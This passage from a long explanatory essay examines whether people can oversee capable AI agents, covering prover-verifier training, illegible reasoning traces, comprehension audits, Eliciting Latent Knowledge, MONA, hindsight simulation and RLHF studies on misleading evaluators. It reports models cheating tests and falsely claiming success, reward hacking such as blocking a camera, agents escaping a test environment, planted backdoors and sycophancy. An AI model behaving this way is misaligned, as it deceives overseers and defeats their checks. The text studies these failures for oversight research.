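Developers can also train models to explain themselves more clearly. The best-known early attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated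 the process.

As training progressed, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although no humans took part in it. Writing for a weaker model had apparently made the solutions easier for people to check too. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check, but the model solved more problems than the one trained to be checkable. Kirchner and colleagues called the checkable model's loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

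People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same method can train a model to write convincing mistakes. The method needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on which solutions are right. For a new theorem or the payment change, a developer would have to hope that the model still writes clearly, as it learned to do on those problems.

Some reasoning traces became harder to read. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, wrote partly unreadable traces but then gave clear answers. The traces were less readable on harder questions, where an overseer most needs them. That year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim" in unusual senses, which readers had to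 work out from context.

It isn't clear how much the models needed the unreadable text to answer correctly. When Jose made a model answer from only the readable parts of its trace, its accuracy fell by about half. But when he sampled several traces for the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to lead to a right answer. If much of the odd text is a by-product of training, developers could remove it with little loss of performance. Both studies show that training can produce unreadable traces, but they tested models that developers have since replaced, so they don't measure how common such traces are in late 2026.

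Many people now cope with hard text as Moshkovitz did, by asking an AI to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote in 2026 that staff have "no choice" but to have another copy of Astra read Astra's output. An AI's explanation can help greatly with length and unfamiliar concepts, but it is another summary that may omit what matters, and the reader may understand less than they think. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI impaired developers' grasp of a programming library they were learning.

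### Examining the people responsible

As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to test that understanding directly. In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The session resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last 90 minutes. The people being questioned get short notice so that they can't cram. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

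At least one member of the team must understand each important aspect of the work, but no one person has to understand all of it. The auditors expect deep understanding of the design, the code and the decisions behind them, and reasonable familiarity with the findings. They don't ask why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully explain that. They judge the team on what it understood when it approved the work, so contributors have to disclose anything they learned afterwards.

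The outcome is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a conditional pass, the team must close the gaps by a deadline. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal use, until the auditors confirm the problem is fixed. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and the company must roll back the affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals should face no discipline, because fear of it would encourage cheating.

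As with sampling an agent's actions, a few random audits are enough to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would also have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that drew few comments from reviewers.

The Yang–Mills committee could not have carried out an audit of this kind, since its members didn't claim to understand the proof they accepted. They had good grounds for accepting it, because they could write down what it had to establish and have a program check it. For most AI research, nobody can write down "this change does nothing harmful" in a form that a program could check, so it matters much more that the people responsible understand the work.

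Even so, the audit tests whether a team understands its work, not whether the work is good. If neither the payment team nor the auditors knew about the refunds, the team could explain the rule against repeated transactions perfectly and pass.

Nobody had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them. They recommend a pilot at a leading AI company, with at least 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and access to the company's systems. One measure of success would be whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if almost every team passed, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. To find out, the auditors could include a few teams that had deliberately approved a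 change without reading it, and see whether those teams failed.

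## Whether people can tell that an action's consequences will be good

A team can understand every line of the payment change and still be wrong about what will happen when customers use it. To judge an action by its consequences, people also have to predict its effects outside the code.

### What the judgement requires

The payment reviewer needs six things:

- The action in its context, because the same 400 lines can be safe with one version of the refund system and harmful with another.
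- A prediction of its effects when a connection drops, when a customer deliberately buys the same thing twice, and when the company sends two equal refunds.
- The relevant facts the agent knows. While testing, the agent may have come across pairs of equal refunds that nobody has told her about.
- A comparison with what would happen otherwise. If she refuses the change, the double charges continue until someone writes a better fix.
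- A time horizon, because a one-day trial would miss a fault that appears only when the company sends its monthly refunds.
- A standard of good, which tells her how many double charges it is worth preventing at the cost of one lost refund.

Decision theory combines these in one formula:

Δ = E[U | a, I] − E[U | a₀, I]

Here *a* is the action, *a*₀ is what would happen otherwise, and *I* is the available information, including the context. *U* is the value of the outcome by the chosen standard and up to the chosen time. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. If Δ is positive, the action is better on average than the alternative.

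Suppose the old code makes 300 double charges a month, and customers notice them and get their money back within days. The new code makes none, but it blocks 20 legitimate refunds a month that nobody notices. Two managers who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether to approve the new code, because it reduces the number of faulty transactions from 300 to 20 but increases the amount of money that customers never get back.

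All of this also applies to changes written by people. A very capable agent adds a difficulty with *I*, because the agent may know things about the action that its overseer doesn't.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Points 28 to 30 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose abilities are at least as broad as a person's. They amount to an argument with five premises:

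1. The AGI is smarter than people in the domain where they use it.
2. It therefore considers options that people don't, and people can neither check all of these nor see all the consequences of what it does.
3. Its outputs pass through the real world, which people only partly understand, before they have their consequences.
4. Any sufficiently powerful action that people cannot already carry out relies on something the AGI has worked out and they haven't.
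5. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out all the results of that action.

He concludes that people cannot inspect an AGI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good.

The part of premise 2 about options matters less than the part about consequences, because a reviewer can reject a harmful fix without knowing which other fixes the agent considered. The part about consequences says that people cannot foresee *all* of them, but an overseer may only need to foresee the important ones.

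Premise 3 is equally true of what human engineers produce. People usually deal with it by building models, running tests and trying things on a small scale first. Yudkowsky answers that the most dangerous actions can't be tried out first, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He compares people faced with an AGI's plan to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study it correctly and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know. They could find out what it does by switching it on, but an overseer may not be able to do that safely with an AGI's plan.

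Premise 4 covers fewer actions than the others because it is only about what Yudkowsky calls a *pivotal act*, one large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He argues that there is no such act that people could check in advance and safely carry out only after checking. He writes that if people could fully understand the effects of an AI's actions beforehand, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. That is plausible for an act that depends on unknown science, but the payment fix depends on facts about refunds that someone in the accounts department already knows.

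The argument is also about what people can do in practice. Yudkowsky says that nothing on his list would be impossible if humanity had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, in claiming that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to research. He argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. People can recognise a good computer science paper they couldn't have written, or test a graphics chip they couldn't have designed. On this view, people can judge an AGI's plan even if they would never have found it themselves.

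Leike made the same case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He pointed out that sports audiences can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and that companies can assess employees in far less time than it takes to do their jobs. He considered academic research a harder case. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, might take over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike also applied the principle to alignment research, both in that post and in his 2023 talk.

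NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% agreement is only about 15 percentage points above chance. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because both might have overlooked the same flaw.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, rejects the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He argues that this intuition comes partly from NP problems, whose solutions are, by definition, easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

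Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one instead of measuring a borderline pile. The payment company could likewise refuse any 400-line change and ask for a version its engineers can easily check. It would lose some good fixes that have no simple version.

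Wentworth thinks this works less well against an adversary, who would look for a program that looks like it obviously halts but doesn't. Christiano answered that someone else could then point out the trick, and asked for examples of flaws that are hard to confirm even after they are pointed out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He also cited juries, which can fail to follow a lawyer who correctly identifies the problem in the other side's case. Christiano said he had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and that laypeople could recognise the flaws fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

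In software, some of these disputes can be settled by demonstration. Christiano noted that an engineer can prove a program is insecure by breaking into it, even if nobody can follow her argument. This requires a copy of the system that she can safely attack, and there is no similar test for a plan whose harm takes ten years to appear.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI comes from whether checking solutions is generally easy. If he assumed it is, he writes, his other views would mostly come to match Christiano's. Checking a solution can be easier than producing it without being easy. If the payment change takes 100 hours to write and 20 to check, a reviewer with one hour still can't check it.

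### A Sudoku, a chess move and a hidden flaw

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example of a puzzle that takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. The checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. A hostile superintelligence could not make a wrong grid pass, because the rules cover everything that matters about the answer.

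A strong chess move is harder to check. Leike notes that spectators can often tell who is ahead by looking at the pieces and their positions, though judging positions well can be difficult. But a player may give up her queen for an advantage that appears ten moves later, and a spectator who counts pieces would call that a blunder. If each side has about 35 legal moves per turn, three moves by each side can be played in about 1.8 billion ways. A good player can quickly rule out most of these. She can also confirm a short forced checkmate by going through the opponent's few replies, but judging other strong moves takes much the same skill as finding them.

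People can still learn which player is stronger by watching a hundred games, even if they understand none of the moves. This works because losing a game does little harm and everyone agrees on who won. But even a long record can be misleading, because ordinary games may never reveal a player's weaknesses. Leike mentions that superhuman Go programs have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

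The payment change has features of both. Its effect on double charges is easy to check by dropping the connection in a test and counting the charges. The refund flaw appears only when someone tries two equal refunds within a minute, so a tester would have to know where to look or try an enormous number of cases to find it. Once someone suggests that test, anyone can run it and see the second refund disappear.

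Leike accepted that malicious code could be much harder to judge than honest code. He gave the example of an AI system that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the backdoor. He also asked whether checking code is still easier than writing it if reviewers can't risk running it because it might break out of its test environment. In that case, he wrote, it could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the hidden flaw.

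These examples suggest that checking works well when the standard is complete, as in Sudoku, or when people can observe the outcome many times, as in chess. With the payment change, people can check only what they think to test. If the agent is honest, it can tell them what to test, so it matters a great deal whether they can learn what it knows.

### Learning what the agent knows

An overseer who knew everything relevant that the agent knew could reward its actions properly, even if the overseer couldn't have come up with them. Christiano calls the problem of giving the overseer this knowledge *informed oversight*. In the formula, the overseer's *I* must be at least as good as the agent's. Even an overseer who is a better programmer than the agent may lack relevant information, such as the contents of a file on refunds that only the agent has read.

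An AI that helps the supervisor could provide the missing information, but the agent might learn to make plans that the supervisor can't judge. Suppose the supervisor can judge plans that play out within a day, and the agent then learns to plan years ahead. The supervisor could approve a plan that looks good tomorrow but turns out badly in five years.

In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano asked what would let the planner acquire this ability without the supervisor acquiring it too. In the simple design he described, both are parts of one neural network and learn from the same data, including the results of the same experiments. Training rewards the planner for plans that people rate highly with the supervisor's help, and rewards the supervisor for accurate answers about what plans will do. The supervisor should therefore also be able to use a discovery that improves the plans.

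Christiano did not claim that this solves the problem. He said he was mainly concerned with cases where the planner has implicit knowledge that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. Sharing data makes it possible for the supervisor to learn what the planner has learned, but doesn't ensure that the supervisor's answers will reflect that knowledge.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes such a case. An AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence whose predicted video looks good. One sequence lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks perfect even though the diamond is gone. The AI had to represent the theft internally to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it contains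 the information that the diamond was stolen.

People could try to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal state, using training cases where they know the answer. The reporter could get all of these right by translating the information in that state into answers, which is the intended behaviour, or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answers in training because people's beliefs are correct in those cases. They give different answers only when the video would mislead people, which is when people need the reporter.

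The payment company could have the same problem. Suppose the new code stops recording refunds that it blocks. The dashboard then shows no double charges or failed refunds, and the reviewer sees no complaints. If she asks whether any refunds will be lost, a reporter that imitates careful reviewers will output "no". More training questions would help only if they included cases where the visible signs mislead reviewers and someone knows the correct answer.

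*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for a training method that would work even in the worst case. For each proposed method, it describes a way training could still produce the wrong kind of reporter. These counterexamples show that the methods are not guaranteed to work, but not that training real models usually produces the wrong kind of reporter.

OpenAI found some encouraging evidence when it compared how well a model could recognise a flawed answer with how well it could point out the flaw when asked. A large gap would mean the model could detect flaws that it didn't report. Leike wrote in 2022 that the gap was surprisingly small and that his team had struggled to produce a clear example of a model doing this. But he was worried that the gap didn't shrink as models got larger. Those models were far less capable than today's, and the people testing them could usually find the right answers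 themselves.

### When there is no clear test of success

Learning everything the agent knows isn't enough for an overseer to evaluate an action if neither of them can judge what the facts imply. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls some judgements *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Saying whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably get it right even if they can't state a precise rule. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about how an AI will behave after release is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

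The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. The agents would produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not *scheming* (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Researchers can't test for scheming by giving the new agent the chance to cause a disaster and seeing what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the new agent.

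Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could go badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming. Agents trained on flawed human judgements learn the flaws. They may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In one example, a research agent names the file for a scheming test `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

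Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. The paper reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Researchers can catch such cases fairly easily because they know the tasks are impossible, but nobody has a known answer to check against when judging how a future agent will behave.

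### Why more evidence may not help

Combining evidence is itself hard to supervise. Suppose ten papers each find that the next agent appears safe. Together they are strong evidence if their possible errors are independent, but if all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI agents work, a mistake in that assumption could undermine them all.

Suppose that before reading the ten papers, people think there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper's test always gives a reassuring result for a safe agent and does so half the time for a scheming one. If the results are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten tests with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Ten reassuring results would therefore lower the probability that the agent is scheming from 50% to about 0.1%.

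Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every agent passes the tests. A scheming agent then passes all ten with probability 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10%. The probability that an agent that passes all ten is scheming is about 9%, some ninety times higher than if the assumption were certain to be true. A hundred more papers based on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

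The payment reviewer may face a small version of this problem. The tests pass, the agent's trace reads well, and a second AI approves the change, but all three checks may miss equal refunds. She could learn more from an accountant than from another AI review, because the accountant is less likely to miss the same thing.

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to three sources. Agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods and assumptions. They suggest borrowing techniques from forecasting and safety engineering, including networks that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such networks help reviewers account for known dependencies, but not for ones they haven't thought of.

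### When people cannot learn from the first mistake

Science has often recovered from bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the error, and the first clear evidence of it could be a catastrophe.

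This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano is more hopeful about learning in advance. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies work. If AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers becomes a problem, he sees a more than 50% chance that researchers can study it the same way. Bowkis and colleagues object that methods that work on weaker systems may not work on systems that exceed human ability.

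The disagreement is about whether small failures resemble large ones. A payment company can learn from a lost refund because the next one will have a similar cause. It could also learn from a leak of all its customer records, but only after the worst had happened. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often safety assessments would be wrong, but their argument shows that people shouldn't treat a convincing assessment as correct, especially if they have never seen how similar assessments turned out.

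### Waiting for the effects

If people are bad at predicting consequences, they could judge an action after seeing them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *RLHS*. They argue that in ordinary RLHF, people often rate an answer before they know how it will work out. The rating then depends on a prediction, which the AI can influence through what it tells them.

In one of the paper's settings, a shopping assistant advises a customer who wants a product with a particular feature, but the assistant doesn't always know whether a product has it. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the assistant after the conversation. In *hindsight simulation*, the customer first sees a simulated outcome, such as buying the product and finding that it lacks the feature, and then rates the assistant. Language models played the customers during training, and the researchers also ran a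 study with people.

Ordinary RLHF made customers happier with the conversation while leaving them worse off, because the assistant learned to sound positive about features it had no information on. Training on ratings based on hindsight produced assistants that served customers' interests better. It had similar benefits for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

Their theoretical analysis suggests that hindsight can help even if the AI's own model of the world generates the simulated outcomes. This could show the overseer some of what the agent knows before any real harm occurs. But the simulation has to include the harm. A simulated week of ordinary payments would show the double charges stopping but might not contain two equal refunds. An agent that wanted approval could also simulate only outcomes that look good, as in the diamond example.

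The experiments used short interactions in which the customer soon learns whether the advice was right. They don't show that people can simulate the consequences of a new kind of AI research, or agree on which simulated future counts as success.

### Approving on foresight alone

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They worry that an agent trained on outcomes will learn a sequence of steps that produces a good score in a way its overseers didn't intend. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the rewards that follow it:

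r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the agent disables the refund log at step 3 and this earns it a high score at step 20, training strengthens both steps. MONA instead gives each action only

r_t + A(s_t, a_t)

where A is the overseer's approval of action a_t in situation s_t. The overseer can consider the long-term future when giving approval, but the agent gets no credit for what actually happens later. It therefore has no training incentive to set up a later reward by taking a step that the overseer doesn't think is good.

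In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were too easy, so its code could pass without solving the task properly. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and its solutions did better when the researchers checked them separately.

In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. It was supposed to push in only one, and a camera was meant to stop it after that. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and push in more, but the MONA agent did not, even though doing so would have earned more reward. In a third experiment, on loan applications, MONA prevented a model from hiding information in one step for use in a later decision.

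MONA stops the agent from learning plans that succeed through later events the overseer failed to foresee, even when those plans are good. A chess player trained this way would give up her queen only if the overseer could see why that was a good move. MONA doesn't make the overseer better at predicting consequences. If the payment reviewer wrongly approves the rule that blocks equal refunds, training rewards the rule. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from fooling the overseer in a single step.

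The two methods protect against different failures. Hindsight could reveal the lost refunds if someone looks for them, while MONA would give the agent no credit for a clean dashboard produced by disabling the log. A company could use the results of old changes to train its reviewers to predict better. But if it scored each new action by its outcome, it would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

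### How much foresight to ask for

Nobody can foresee all the consequences of any action. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit named Richard who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that many ordinary acts also have vast effects, because they change who meets whom and which people are later born, and that the effects anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. He uses this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its consequences are best.

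Yudkowsky's premise that people can't see *all* the consequences of an AGI's actions is, taken literally, true of every action, so it can't explain why an AGI is a special problem. People can oversee a junior employee well without knowing all the consequences of the employee's actions.

Hilary Greaves gives a reason not to despair about ordinary acts in *Cluelessness* (2016). When someone helps an old lady across the road, the act might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might leaving her there. There is no reason to think either more likely. The expected difference between the two options therefore has two parts:

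Δ = Δ_foreseeable + Δ_unforeseeable

and the second is zero on average, which leaves the foreseeable part to decide the matter. Lenman doubts that people are entitled to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. Greaves defends doing so in these simple cases.

Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Donating to a charity that prevents malaria saves children's lives, but it may also affect population size, which could have large good and bad effects later. There are real reasons to expect both, and nobody knows how to weigh them. She calls this *complex cluelessness*. The unknown effects no longer cancel out, and it isn't clear what a reasonable person should conclude.

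An agent can also break the symmetry by choosing an action because of an effect its overseer can't see. The overseer then can't assume that unseen effects cancel out. The reviewer's ignorance about who will be born in 2090 gives her no reason to approve or refuse the payment change. Her ignorance about refunds is different, because the new rule systematically ignores second transactions and the agent may have known what that would do. The sceptic can therefore accept that everyone is clueless about the distant future and still say that overseeing a capable agent is an extra problem.

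The sceptic can also demand only that overseers rule out catastrophe, not that they get everything right. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he believes people are not on course to meet even that standard. People can sometimes rule out catastrophe without predicting what an action will do.

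For the payment change, the company can limit what the new code can do. It can run the code for 1% of customers, deny it access to their records, cap the money it can move in a day and keep the old version ready. If those customers normally receive refunds worth $2,000 a day, and the company compares the code's records with the bank's every evening, it can limit the loss to about $2,000. The reviewer might still approve a bad change, but she would have good reason to think the damage would be small and repairable.

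This lets people judge what the code can reach instead of predicting everything it will do. They can get that wrong too, as OpenAI did in July when its agents broke out of their test environment. Limits on single actions may also fail to contain the combined effect of many actions, for example if thousands of agents each move a permitted amount of money.

Some actions are useful only because of effects that such limits would prevent. A company can undo a payment change, but it can't take back a new AI model's weights after releasing them to the public. A pivotal act, by definition, changes the whole world. Before approving actions like these, overseers need good evidence about the worst things that could happen, and they can't get it by limiting the action.

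## What happens when outputs are selected for human approval

Limiting what new code can access reduces the harm from a mistaken approval but doesn't make one less likely. How often a reviewer approves bad changes depends partly on how developers trained the agent. If they trained it to produce outputs that people approve, its remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss.

### Good and rated good

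Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores for an output:

- R* measures whether the output is really correct, according to experts with no time limit or a full set of tests.
- R_human is the rating a person gives in the time available.
- R_train is the score that drives training, usually from a model that predicts human ratings.

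RLHF raises R_train, but it raises R* only if higher-scoring outputs are also more often correct. For example, a change to a payment system that loses refunds has a low R*. It still gets a high R_human if the reviewer doesn't notice the loss, and a high R_train if the reward model predicts that she won't.

When a human engineer adds a refund bug by accident, nothing about how the bug arose makes it especially hard to spot, so the reviewer has her usual chance of catching it. Now suppose an agent writes 1,000 faulty changes during training, and raters catch 800 and reward the other 200. Training makes changes like the 800 rarer and changes like the 200 more common, so the agent's later mistakes will tend to resemble the ones that raters missed. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, just as moths come to match tree bark because birds eat the ones they can see.

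Raters' habits determine which mistakes remain after selection. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers often skimmed them. When an answer was fluent and well organised, they tended to fill in its gaps and resolve its contradictions themselves. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data by Sharma and colleagues, in which people were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

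### What an approval is worth

Suppose 80% of an agent's outputs are correct, and a reviewer passes 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The chance that an approved output is correct is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.80 = 95%.

Approval is useful here, because it raises the chance that an output is correct from 80% to 95%. Now suppose selection has left only wrong outputs that pass 90% of the time, while the agent still gets 80% of its tasks right. The chance becomes

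(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 81%.

The company can now learn almost nothing from the reviewer's approval, although she is as careful as before. Her approval rate has also risen from 80% to 94%, so a manager who tracked only approvals would think the agent had improved.

Selection can have this effect even without training. Suppose the agent cannot solve a fifth of its tasks, so every attempt at them is wrong. It writes ten versions of each change and submits one that an automatic judge approves. The judge misses the same flaws as the reviewer. If each wrong version independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%.

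Selecting outputs for human approval usually helps on tasks the agent can solve, because people approve correct outputs more often than wrong ones. It does the most harm when the agent produces no correct output, or when a wrong output looks better than the correct one.

Experiments with AI judges have produced this effect. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) applied best-of-N selection, which generates several outputs and keeps the one a judge rates highest, to a coding task. The selection procedure exploited weaknesses in a judge configuration supplied by a software framework, even though it had no access to the right answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its score. One test case had the wrong label, so the agent lost marks for correctly reporting missing tax clauses.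 The program then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues call their experiment the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on people. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced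 an output.

The researchers tried two training scores on the reading task. The general score came from a model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the task-specific score came from a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. On the programming task, programs scored well if they passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

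| Task and training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely increased. With the task-specific score, evaluators did worse than chance.

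Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they did worse. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and avoided mistakes that evaluators usually looked for. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

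These results apply to hurried reviewers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Reading that much takes 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so nobody could have checked an argument against the whole passage in three minutes.

### What the follow-ups found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this evidence. They found that the training code for the reading task cut the passages so short that about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The trained model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer. The model that scored its answers couldn't recognise a right one either, because it wasn't given the passage.

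The original result seems fragile. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general score, but they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the pattern of an improving score with falling accuracy disappeared. The pattern was also absent when they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the passages again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance.

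They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two training runs. In the programming task, the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that task's result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the scoring model's information, because real reviewers often lack the time to check long documents, and that many companies also shorten texts in training.

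The two sets of results fit together fairly well. When a model can find the right answer and its judge can check it, being right earns a high score. When neither is possible, the model can raise its score only by being more convincing. Chandna and colleagues regard the second situation as a bug that a developer would fix. With a very capable agent, the developer may be unable to fix the judge's inability to check answers, because some of the work is beyond any judge. But the agent may well know the right answer, so Wen's experiment isn't a close model of that case either.

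Other studies have mixed results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test where the model advised shoppers, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and statements that were true but misleading. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested whether models fake compliance with harmful requests by giving deliberately useless answers. Among six publicly available models, it found no significant difference in this behavior between those trained on preferences and those trained only on examples. However, this is a different kind of dishonesty, with no human raters involved, and six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

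Selection for approval has also gone wrong in a released product. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update. Users could easily see this flaw, unlike a lost refund, which might go unnoticed for months.

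None of these follow-ups repeated Wen's human evaluation with a current model. They support the claim that training on approval can make mistakes harder to see, but don't show how often this happens with the agents companies use in late 2026.

### Persuading people and misleading a reviewer

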